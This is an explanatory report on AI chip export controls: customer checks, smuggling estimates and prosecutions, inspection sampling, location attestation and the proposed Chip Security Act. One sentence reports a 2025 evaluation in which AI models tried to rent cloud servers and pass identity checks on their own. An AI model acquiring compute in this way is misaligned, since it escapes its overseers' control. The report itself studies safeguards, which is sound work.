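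The shorter list of approved buyers seems to have shifted Chinese demand more than reduced it, because it encouraged companies that could not buy chips to lease them. The quota's effect is harder to judge. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", and data centres in that position may have to cut back. A source told CNBC about a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 per cent more in advance than a customer from elsewhere. In October a B300 system that sells for about 600,000 dollars internationally reportedly fetched 2.8 million dollars in China.

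These prices show that the best chips are scarce in China, but several policies could have caused the scarcity. Beijing was holding back large H200 imports, and Chinese demand for AI chips was well above 5 million a year against a domestic supply of at most 3.5 million. Lenders were also charging for the risk of a future ban on rentals. BIS then issued its rule within weeks of the reported quota, so their effects will be hard to separate in later data. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* calls the quota's effect unclear. It also reports that B300s had been found in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom, so some chips were still reaching buyers whom Nvidia had not approved.

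Nvidia can change its own limits overnight, and a partner that wants next year's chips has good reason to comply. But nobody outside the company can read the terms or appeal against a refusal, and Nvidia profits from the sales it is supposed to be limiting. The quota also depends on the partner knowing which of its customers are Chinese, which was hard to establish in the Megaspeed case.

### An experiment with shell companies

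The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran the best-known test of ownership checks and described it in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They studied firms that set up companies for clients, including shell companies, which have no business of their own and let their owners sign contracts or hold money under another name. Under international standards, these firms should establish who the real owner is, normally from certified identity documents.

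The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They varied the contents at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the details they had changed. Some emails appeared to come from low-risk countries, while others gave the sender a background suggesting corruption or links to terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

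In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms were no more careful when reminded of the rules, and were less careful when offered extra money. They were also surprisingly indifferent to signs of obvious criminal risk.

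The percentages describe what firms asked for by email. Some firms might have demanded documents before completing a sale, and those that never replied may have been refusing. Even so, a dishonest customer needs only one firm that doesn't ask for documents, and if 22 per cent of replies include no such request, the customer will find one after four or five replies on average.

This experiment is directly relevant to AI chips because a barred buyer can use a shell company as the customer named on the lease. The compute provider then has to find out who owns the shell company, which the firm that created it may never have done. A national register of companies helps little if it only repeats what that firm submitted.

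### What checks on money have achieved

The experiment measured whether firms ask the right questions, not whether the answers reduce crime. The available estimates of the effect on crime are discouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about 1.6 trillion dollars in 2009, and that authorities were seizing or freezing less than 1 per cent of such flows, probably about 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, concluded in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and estimated that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

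Both estimates depend on totals that criminals try to hide, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. Seizures are also an incomplete measure of success, because they don't count the people whom the checks deterred, the arrests that bank records led to, or the money criminals have to pay for help with laundering. No country has suspended the rules at random to measure how much more laundering would occur. But if the checks kept most dirty money out of the banks, the amount in circulation would presumably be much smaller than these estimates suggest.

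Pol's figures point to a risk for customer checks on compute. Governments can count the forms providers fill in and the procedures they adopt, but both may increase every year while just as many barred customers get through.

### Why compute may be easier to check than money

Hidden owners and intermediaries make it hard for compute providers to check customers, as they do for banks. A front company can pass a check at either kind of business, and each intermediary puts another company between the provider and the real customer. The incentives are also similar, because a provider loses revenue when it turns a customer away and may never learn that a customer it accepted was barred.

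A money launderer can divide a large sum into thousands of ordinary-looking payments, but someone training an advanced model needs many chips on a fast network for weeks or months. Renting 758 H100s at 2.80 dollars an hour each would cost about 18.6 million dollars a year, and a new company with no known investors would find it hard to explain where that money came from. A provider also has months to notice that a customer's use doesn't fit its stated purpose, while a bank may have seconds before a payment leaves.

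There are also far fewer sellers to supervise. The shell-company researchers wrote to more than 3,700 firms, but only a limited number of providers can offer a cluster of several thousand advanced chips. BIS or Nvidia could visit most of those providers.

Few sellers don't guarantee few failures, though. Suppose that only 20 providers can fill a particular order and that each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a disguised customer. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all 20 would refuse is:

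0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent

The customer would therefore have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one provider willing to serve it. In reality the decisions are not independent, because a good disguise may fool every provider and a customer who approaches many of them may attract attention. If the first provider to recognise the customer warned the other 19, the customer's chances would drop sharply. Egan and Heim proposed information sharing for customers who split their orders, and the case for sharing refusals is at least as strong.

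The analogy with banks also fails because stopping some barred customers may not be enough. A bank that stops half of all illicit payments has made crime more expensive. But if checks stop only one of two barred companies from getting a large cluster, the other may still train a model that other people can copy. However, a provider can end the rental as soon as it discovers the deception, and the customer then loses any unused compute.

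### Where checks are weakest

Checks work best when a customer needs a single large cluster. Training usually requires one, but inference is easier to divide among unconnected sites. A company that, like Moonshot, wants chips to serve its models could in principle spread its demand over several providers with little loss, and no provider would see the total demand.

Resellers are the second weak point. The remote access rule covers access through intermediaries, and Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the things that can trigger a licence requirement. It advises operators to ban resale to restricted-country companies in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate a customer. These terms give the operator a legal remedy once it discovers a breach, but it still has to look for breaches.

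Independent inspection of customer checks would help, and US rules already require it for chip performance, which is easier to measure. BIS's conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, printed in the Federal Register (2026), require a qualified third-party laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. But the recipient carries out the "rigorous" customer checks itself, and nobody independent has to verify that it knows its customers.

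Small online marketplaces, where owners rent out spare chips by the hour, may ask for little more than a payment method. They seldom offer the fast networking that a large training run needs, so they matter more for small projects and for inference. AI programs may also try to become customers. In *RepliBench*, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, the leading models of the time could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks.

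### Cost, privacy and competition

The cost of a check is easiest to justify for large orders. If investigating a customer's owners cost 50,000 dollars, that would be less than 0.3 per cent of the first year's bill for the customer renting 758 H100s. A student who rents one H100 for five hours pays about 14 dollars, so even a 20-dollar identity check would cost more than the compute. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered every foreign account and would have created many cases like the student's, which schemes that apply only to large users avoid.

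The remote access rule also creates work for companies that supply no chips. Katten advises lenders to add export controls to their checks before financing a data centre, and to treat a breach as a possible default. Operators outside the five newly listed countries can keep serving ordinary customers without a licence, but they must collect enough information to show that this is what they are doing.

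The first privacy objection is that a provider storing passport details and home addresses for thousands of directors and shareholders becomes a target for thieves. Restricting full checks to large customers reduces the number of people affected, most of whom have already given the same details to a bank. The documents that are still stored would be no safer, so providers would need to strictly limit access to them and set a date for deleting them.

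The remote access rule also raises a concern about commercial secrecy, because a server maker has to learn about a data centre's customers, some of which may compete with the server maker or buy from its competitors. An operator might satisfy the rule by describing its procedure and giving a total for restricted-country companies, while withholding the names of everyone else. BIS has not confirmed that this would be enough, so a seller worried about penalties will probably ask for more.

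Checks based on nationality can also harm people whom no rule bars. A Chinese minority shareholder does not by itself create a licence requirement, but a provider may find it cheaper to reject the customer than to investigate. Banks have treated charities and money-transfer companies they considered risky this way. A government could reduce the problem by telling providers quickly whether a particular customer needs a licence, and by penalising failures to investigate more heavily than honest mistakes.

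Small providers have the strongest complaint about competition. Amazon or Microsoft can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, but a new company with a few hundred chips cannot. Nvidia's reported quota also puts small providers at a disadvantage, since a large American provider has plenty of non-Chinese customers and a small one in Johor may not. Shared checking services would lower the fixed cost, and a threshold would spare providers whose customers all stay well below it. Neither measure would help a small provider that relies on Chinese demand, because the policy is meant to end that business.

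## How many AI chips are smuggled or stolen, and what prevents it?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand AI chips into China by the end of 2025. The most recent estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as more than two. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

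The estimate covers diversion, in which someone buys chips and then sends them where no licence allows. It leaves out rented chips in other countries. Thieves can also steal chips from lorries, warehouses or running data centres.

### Diversion and theft leave different evidence

Researchers can study diversion through indictments, guilty pleas, customs data and the sellers who advertise banned chips in China, but these sources contain almost nothing about theft. The cases on Epoch AI's list are all about buyers, brokers or resellers, and none of the American prosecutions described below includes a charge of stealing chips. Thefts could still be common, because the owner of a stolen pallet would report it to the local police and an insurer, and it might not appear in these sources. This evidence therefore can't provide an estimate of how many chips are stolen in transit or from data centres.

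Boxed servers in transit are probably easier to steal than servers running in a data centre. Nobody is using them, so days may pass before anyone notices a loss. In a running data centre, a thief has to get a machine weighing more than 100 kilograms past the guards, and unplugging it stops the customer's work. Spare parts and broken boards awaiting repair are easier to take than running servers, particularly for employees. One eight-chip H200 server sold for over $900,000 in China in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but a thief who wants the model rather than the hardware would do better to copy its weights over the network.

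### How researchers estimate smuggling

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 had arrived in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

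CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, to get a range of estimates. The model had two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies bought small lots from resellers and sent them on. In the other, cloud companies acting as fronts bought large lots from server makers and passed on part of them. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

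Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips from both ends. At the export end, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divided by 0.25 on the assumption that roughly a quarter of diversion becomes public. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.1 million without the discount.

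At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each one sold in a year. For 2024 it used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of each range, measured in ratios, gives a rough version of the calculation:

√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 sellers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips each

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 143,000 chips. The two lowest values would give fewer than 8,000 chips and the two highest would give 1.8 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from how many chips a typical seller sells.

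| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

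The last three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its count of sellers. Epoch AI's other method uses a list of allegations, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the compute in that list: servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and chips missing from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 chips imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites, and the authorities have not established that the rest went to China.

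Customs records provide a separate way to estimate smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide shipments that exporters concealed. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. But some of those servers may have contained no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling.

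C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only what documents openly name. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought within about six months. These figures are far below the estimates, as expected, since smugglers try to keep such records clean. But they show that some chips arrived, and this finding doesn't depend on assumptions about detection rates.

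### What prosecutors have charged and proved

Between President Trump's return to office and November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to a government statement reported by Business Today. The main cases follow a similar route, which *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces through court papers. A front company buys the chips, false documents name an end user outside China, and the chips go to China through South-East Asia.

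| Case | Quantity or value | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas, announced December 2025 | $160 million of chips ordered, about $50 million worth reached China | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
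| Relabelling in New Jersey, December 2025 | More than $30 million of equipment seized | Two people charged |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million worth diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, California, October 2026 | About $300 million of servers | Owner arrested |

Some of the front companies were crude. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that ALX was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips ALX shipped. Janford called itself a real estate firm, but prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Hao Global had been inactive for ten years before it began operating out of a vacant office suite to buy chips, according to Covering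 Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

The headline values in these cases can overstate how many chips reached China. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo, according to his plea agreement, which The Wire China reviewed. The Department of Justice says he and others "exported and attempted to export" $160 million worth of chips. But Epoch AI, using the same agreement, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. Lenovo describes the deal as an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. An American seller needs no export licence for such a sale, so the remote access rule's questions about foreign data centres would not have come up.

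The Super Micro case is much larger and involves insiders. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, co-founder Wally Liaw and Taiwan-based manager Steven Chang told a company in South-East Asia what to order and helped it pose as the end user. Prosecutors say that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China, and that at least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was in Thailand and that Alibaba received the servers, which Alibaba denies.

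The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Willy Sun, a broker in the scheme, pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The plea came after Epoch AI's estimate and strengthens the largest case in that estimate, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China.

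The Earthmade case came to light through an arrest. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the smuggling accusation against the company's owner, and Dennis adds that $176 million moved through bank transfers. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Shipments there needed no licence until the remote access rule. The new requirement makes it harder to falsify paperwork, but a smuggler can still buy through an American company or choose a country that BIS has not listed.

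### What a black-market price shows

A B300 system reportedly sold in China for $2.8 million, about 4.7 times the international price of about $600,000. It was probably an eight-chip server, since a 72-chip cabinet would cost several times more than $600,000. Reported deals in 2024 had smaller markups. One broker arranged a $103 million order that Epoch AI values at about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, and another sold servers worth $180 million for $230 million.

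A premium this large is a sign of scarcity, because competition would drive the price down if anyone could import unlimited B300s for $600,000 plus a little shipping. The premium's rise since 2024 suggests that the shortage has worsened, although the evidence is a few reported deals for different kinds of chip.

The price of smuggled chips doesn't show how many are coming in. At $2.8 million a server, smugglers might sell 5,000 chips a year if demand is small or 200,000 if it is enormous. In 2025 the price was high and smugglers still sold many chips. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* relays the Financial Times' finding that smugglers sold $1 billion worth in the three months after the United States tightened its controls.

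A premium also doesn't show which government caused the shortage. The price of the H200 server that sold for over $900,000 had roughly tripled in a year, even though the United States had begun to license H200 sales during that time. Tom's Hardware reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, so Chinese import policy could account for much of the rise.

The premium does show what smugglers stand to gain. A smuggler who pays $600,000 for each server and sells at $2.8 million could lose three out of every four to customs and still come out ahead:

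4 × 600,000 = 2,400,000 dollars spent, against 2,800,000 earned

Transport, bribes and the middlemen's cut would use up some of the difference. At the twofold premium of 2024, the same smuggler would have lost money if officials had seized more than half the servers. At present prices, seizures alone are therefore a weak deterrent. Prison sentences (up to 20 years for an export violation) and being cut off from suppliers probably deter smugglers more.

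### Records, serial numbers and locks

A custody record lists every transfer of a chip, including the date, the serial number, who handed it over and who received it. An investigator who finds a smuggled server can use the record to trace its chips to the last owner who signed for them. CNAS wants BIS to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled chips. The United States has also sought help from transit countries. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

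Such a record doesn't show where chips go after its last entry. In the Super Micro case, the South-East Asian company did receive the servers, so a record of that delivery would have been accurate. The alleged lie was that the company had kept them.

Serial numbers are meant to expose this lie, but the stickers they are printed on are easy to move. Prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker peeling labels off with a hair dryer and attaching them to dummy servers. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen quoted a report by The Information that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied serial numbers onto other servers. A more reliable check is to switch on the server and read the number stored in the chip's electronics. Engineers have also proposed verifying chips' locations remotely, which would reduce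 the need for visits.

Access control means using guards, locked cages and entry logs to limit who can touch the hardware. It works against outside thieves, and against employees if two people must be present whenever someone removes a machine. It does not prevent diversion, because the smuggler owns the chips and controls access to them.

Nvidia can also make smuggled chips less useful by refusing to support or repair them. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that a company spokesman said Nvidia provides neither service for restricted products, and that building a data centre from smuggled chips was extremely difficult. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, though, many Chinese buyers manage without Nvidia's help.

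### How many chips must an inspector check?

An end-use inspection is a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 99 per cent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance that the inspector finds all 300 is:

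0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspector therefore discovers the gap about 95 per cent of the time while checking only 3 per cent of the chips. The inspector must draw the sample from the sales records, because a sample drawn from the shelves would never include a missing chip.

The chance of detecting missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 are missing, checking 300 still gives about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. But if only ten out of 10,000 are missing, the same number of checks gives just a 26 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 2,600 checks.

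Chips usually disappear a whole server at a time, so the eight chips in a server are almost always present or missing together. The inspector therefore has to sample servers as if each were a single item. Inspecting 38 servers covers 304 chips, about the same number as before, but if 13 of the data centre's 1,250 servers are gone, those 38 checks find a gap only about a third of the time. The inspector has to check far more than 38 servers.

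These estimates assume that the inspector can tell a real server from a fake. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team made a complete count of 2,107 servers and found nothing wrong, but prosecutors say the buyer had filled its storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. If a fake fools the inspector nine times out of ten, the 300 random checks in the first example have only a 26 per cent chance of finding the gap.

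Inspectors would detect empty replicas if they required the owner to run the sampled servers. Giving little notice would also help. EconoTimes reports that Sun and his associates were swapping stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, and that Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm to answer questions. An inspector can also check whether the building can accommodate the servers ordered. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer did not have the capacity to store or use so many. BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to ask whether a customer has enough power, cooling and space. Asking about the electricity supply might have exposed the fraud sooner than counting boxes did.

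### Does BIS have enough inspectors?

CNAS put BIS's total budget for 2025 at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. It estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, Congress approved a 23 per cent increase, which would bring the total to roughly $235 million, with several million reserved for semiconductor enforcement. That total is less than a tenth of what the Super Micro servers cost. BIS also has to enforce controls on many other goods, including controls imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

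We can estimate how many inspectors BIS would need to check data centres, though its budget does not show how many it can send. If each inspection covers 300 servers at ten minutes each, it takes 50 hours. Visiting each of Malaysia's 55 running data centres twice a year would then take 5,500 hours, or about three full-time inspectors, and perhaps six with travel and paperwork. Many of those sites contain no advanced chips, so the number could be lower. Covering Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and any country that smugglers turned to next would require more inspectors.

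On these assumptions, a few dozen inspectors could cover the main transit countries, and even BIS's present budget could probably support them. Getting access is harder, because American officials can enter a foreign data centre only if its government or owner agrees, and arranging a visit gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Inspections can work where governments cooperate. For example, ALX failed a BIS check in Singapore, and prosecutors used this in their case. BIS could make access a condition of each export licence, so that an owner who refused an unannounced visit would receive no more chips.

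### Paying people to report smuggling

A large smuggling scheme needs many people to keep quiet. In the Super Micro case, these would have included the logistics firm's packers, the warehouse staff and whoever built thousands of dummy servers. CNAS proposes paying such people for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for reports of securities fraud. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for export controls.

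CNAS estimates that each of several smuggling cases in 2024 could have led to penalties above $200 million. An informant would receive $20 million to $60 million of a $200 million penalty, enough to tempt even a well-paid broker to report smuggling. CNAS also suggests letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, which would help when BIS lacks the staff to pursue a case.

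Either reward depends on the government collecting the money. The federal prosecutor in Houston said that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", so a share of its fine might be worth very little. Rewards would be most effective against manufacturers, large distributors and cloud companies, which can pay. The government would have to pay rewards from a fund that did not depend on each case's fine to reach people who work for shell companies.

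## Can a chip report its location or refuse unauthorised use?

An AI chip can help prove roughly where it is, and Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run software for this purpose. A chip that checks for a permit before running is still only a proposal, and Nvidia says its chips contain no switch for disabling them remotely.

Either ability would overcome a weakness of serial numbers. A smuggler can move a serial number sticker onto a dummy server, but the dummy cannot sign a message with a secret key that exists only inside the real chip.

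### How signal delay limits distance

Each recent AI chip contains its own cryptographic key and can use it to sign a statement about its identity, a process called attestation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to use attestation to check a chip's location. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. It uses a new number each time so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

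Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 2,000 kilometres, out and back:

10 milliseconds × 200 km = 2,000 km

2,000 km ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server, and usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip add delay. A chip 300 kilometres away, connected by 450 kilometres of cable and with 2 milliseconds of equipment delay, would answer in 6.5 milliseconds. That response time would show only that the chip was within 650 kilometres.

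An owner can loosen this limit by delaying the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't tighten it, because no signal travels faster than light. Delay therefore doesn't help a smuggler in Shenzhen who wants a chip to appear to be in Malaysia. However, radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so a strict regulator would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

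The limit is more useful in places farther from China. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is about 1,950 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip answers a server in Johor within 19 milliseconds (12 on the stricter assumption), it cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is outside China, and delays in ordinary equipment could take up most of that time. In northern Vietnam, the landmark server would therefore need to be very close to the data centre.

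Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every server's circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such method that still works if an attacker controls some of the servers. Another method calculates the chip's most likely position from all the delays. This is more precise, but it assumes that the delays are ordinary, so it provides weaker evidence when the chip's owner wants to mislead.

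The check also depends on the chip keeping its key secret, since anyone with a copy could answer in its place.

A chip smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen would stop responding to the server in Johor, without revealing its new location. A chip that was broken, unplugged or in storage would also stop responding. If 1 per cent of 100,000 lawfully held chips failed to respond in a given week, the regulator would have 1,000 chips to ask about, though most might respond the following week. The regulator would have good reason to send an inspector when a chip fails to respond, but little basis for accusing anyone.

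*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible, estimates that it would take two to four years, and describes its precision as relatively low. That precision is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres in Johor. These ratings are expert judgements. A convincing test would place chips at known sites, include some uncooperative owners, and report how often the check identified the right country.

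### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software for managing large numbers of chips. Nvidia presented it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data about the chips without changing their settings and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

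Most of the data collected by Nvidia's monitoring software are unrelated to smuggling. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists power use, heat, how busy the chips and their memory are, traffic between machines, and differences in installed software. The software also shows where each chip is operating. It determines the location from chip data and network signal delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

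The evidence is stronger for newer chips. TecnoAndroid reports that the software uses attestation to confirm the identity and configuration of chips from the two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without that confirmation. An inspector checking an H100's record must therefore rely more on the customer's server being trustworthy.

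The software was optional at first. Nvidia then made it a condition for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. They are supposed to use the software to show BIS what chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. Nvidia has also not given a starting date or explained exactly how location checks will work during an audit.

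Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. Nvidia's figure measures how widely customers have installed the software and doesn't show how many diverted chips it would find.

Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's own server, and the customer can switch it off. If the customer removes it, the chips work as before. Jacobs concluded at the launch that a voluntary system was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to take part. Making it compulsory helps with companies that want to buy more chips from Nvidia, but a front company that intends to disappear after one large order has little reason to comply.

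A check that the owner could not remove would have to be part of the chip's firmware, the software that controls how it starts and runs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that manufacturers could send out a firmware update to make secure delay checks automatic. Even then, an owner could disconnect the chip from the internet and keep using it, unless the chip was designed to stop working without regular approval.

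A chip's location also does not show who is using it. If a company in Shenzhen rents a cluster in Johor, every chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. Tencent's lease from Oracle would pass a location check. In such cases, the remote access rule still depends on customer checks.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some check on diversion. It is one of the three bills that congressional negotiators have agreed to put in the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a detailed text of the Act to the House version on 28 June 2026, but the final wording may differ.

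The text applies to AI chips for data centres, and to products that contain them, when someone exports them, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within one. Each must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether it has gone illegally to an embargoed country or another that the Commerce Secretary names. The text allows several kinds:

- regular inspections or stocktaking at the approved site;
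- regular statements from an American company or its subsidiary, or another body the Secretary considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- other methods that give the Secretary significant confidence.

Before Nvidia's chief executive appeared at a Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that any chip leaving the United States should have a tag showing its destination country, Eastland reported. Huizenga's text is looser and lets requirements vary by region and by owner. Microsoft could satisfy it for a data centre in Malaysia by proving that it keeps secure control of the chips and certifying that none is missing, while the Secretary could demand location checks from a new company in the same town.

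| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Secretary must or may do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms, with their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism |
| Two years, then yearly for three more years | Study stronger mechanisms and report on them |
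| Up to two years after completing a study | May require the stronger mechanisms |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the main requirement would be due a year later. An order for stronger mechanisms based on the first study could come as late as December 2030. The original text of the bill, which the U.S. Congress published in 2025, would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days.

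The later studies must examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. For each method, officials would have to estimate its effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The cost estimate would be especially useful because a protection that costs $50,000 per chip to defeat may deter a reseller even if a government could pay.

Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area), or hardware changes for location checks. But the clause does not expressly forbid the Secretary from ordering a kill switch, and the studies could recommend other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

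BIS could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and require sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. Malaysia's trade minister has been asking for something similar. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill requires chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, but Huizenga's text says only that the Secretary "may" include a duty to report chips that fail a check, after allowing time for repairs. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as they are under the remote access rule.

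The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that an earlier version of the bill would need ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. It doesn't estimate the cost of building and running the mechanisms, which is what chipmakers and data centres worry about.

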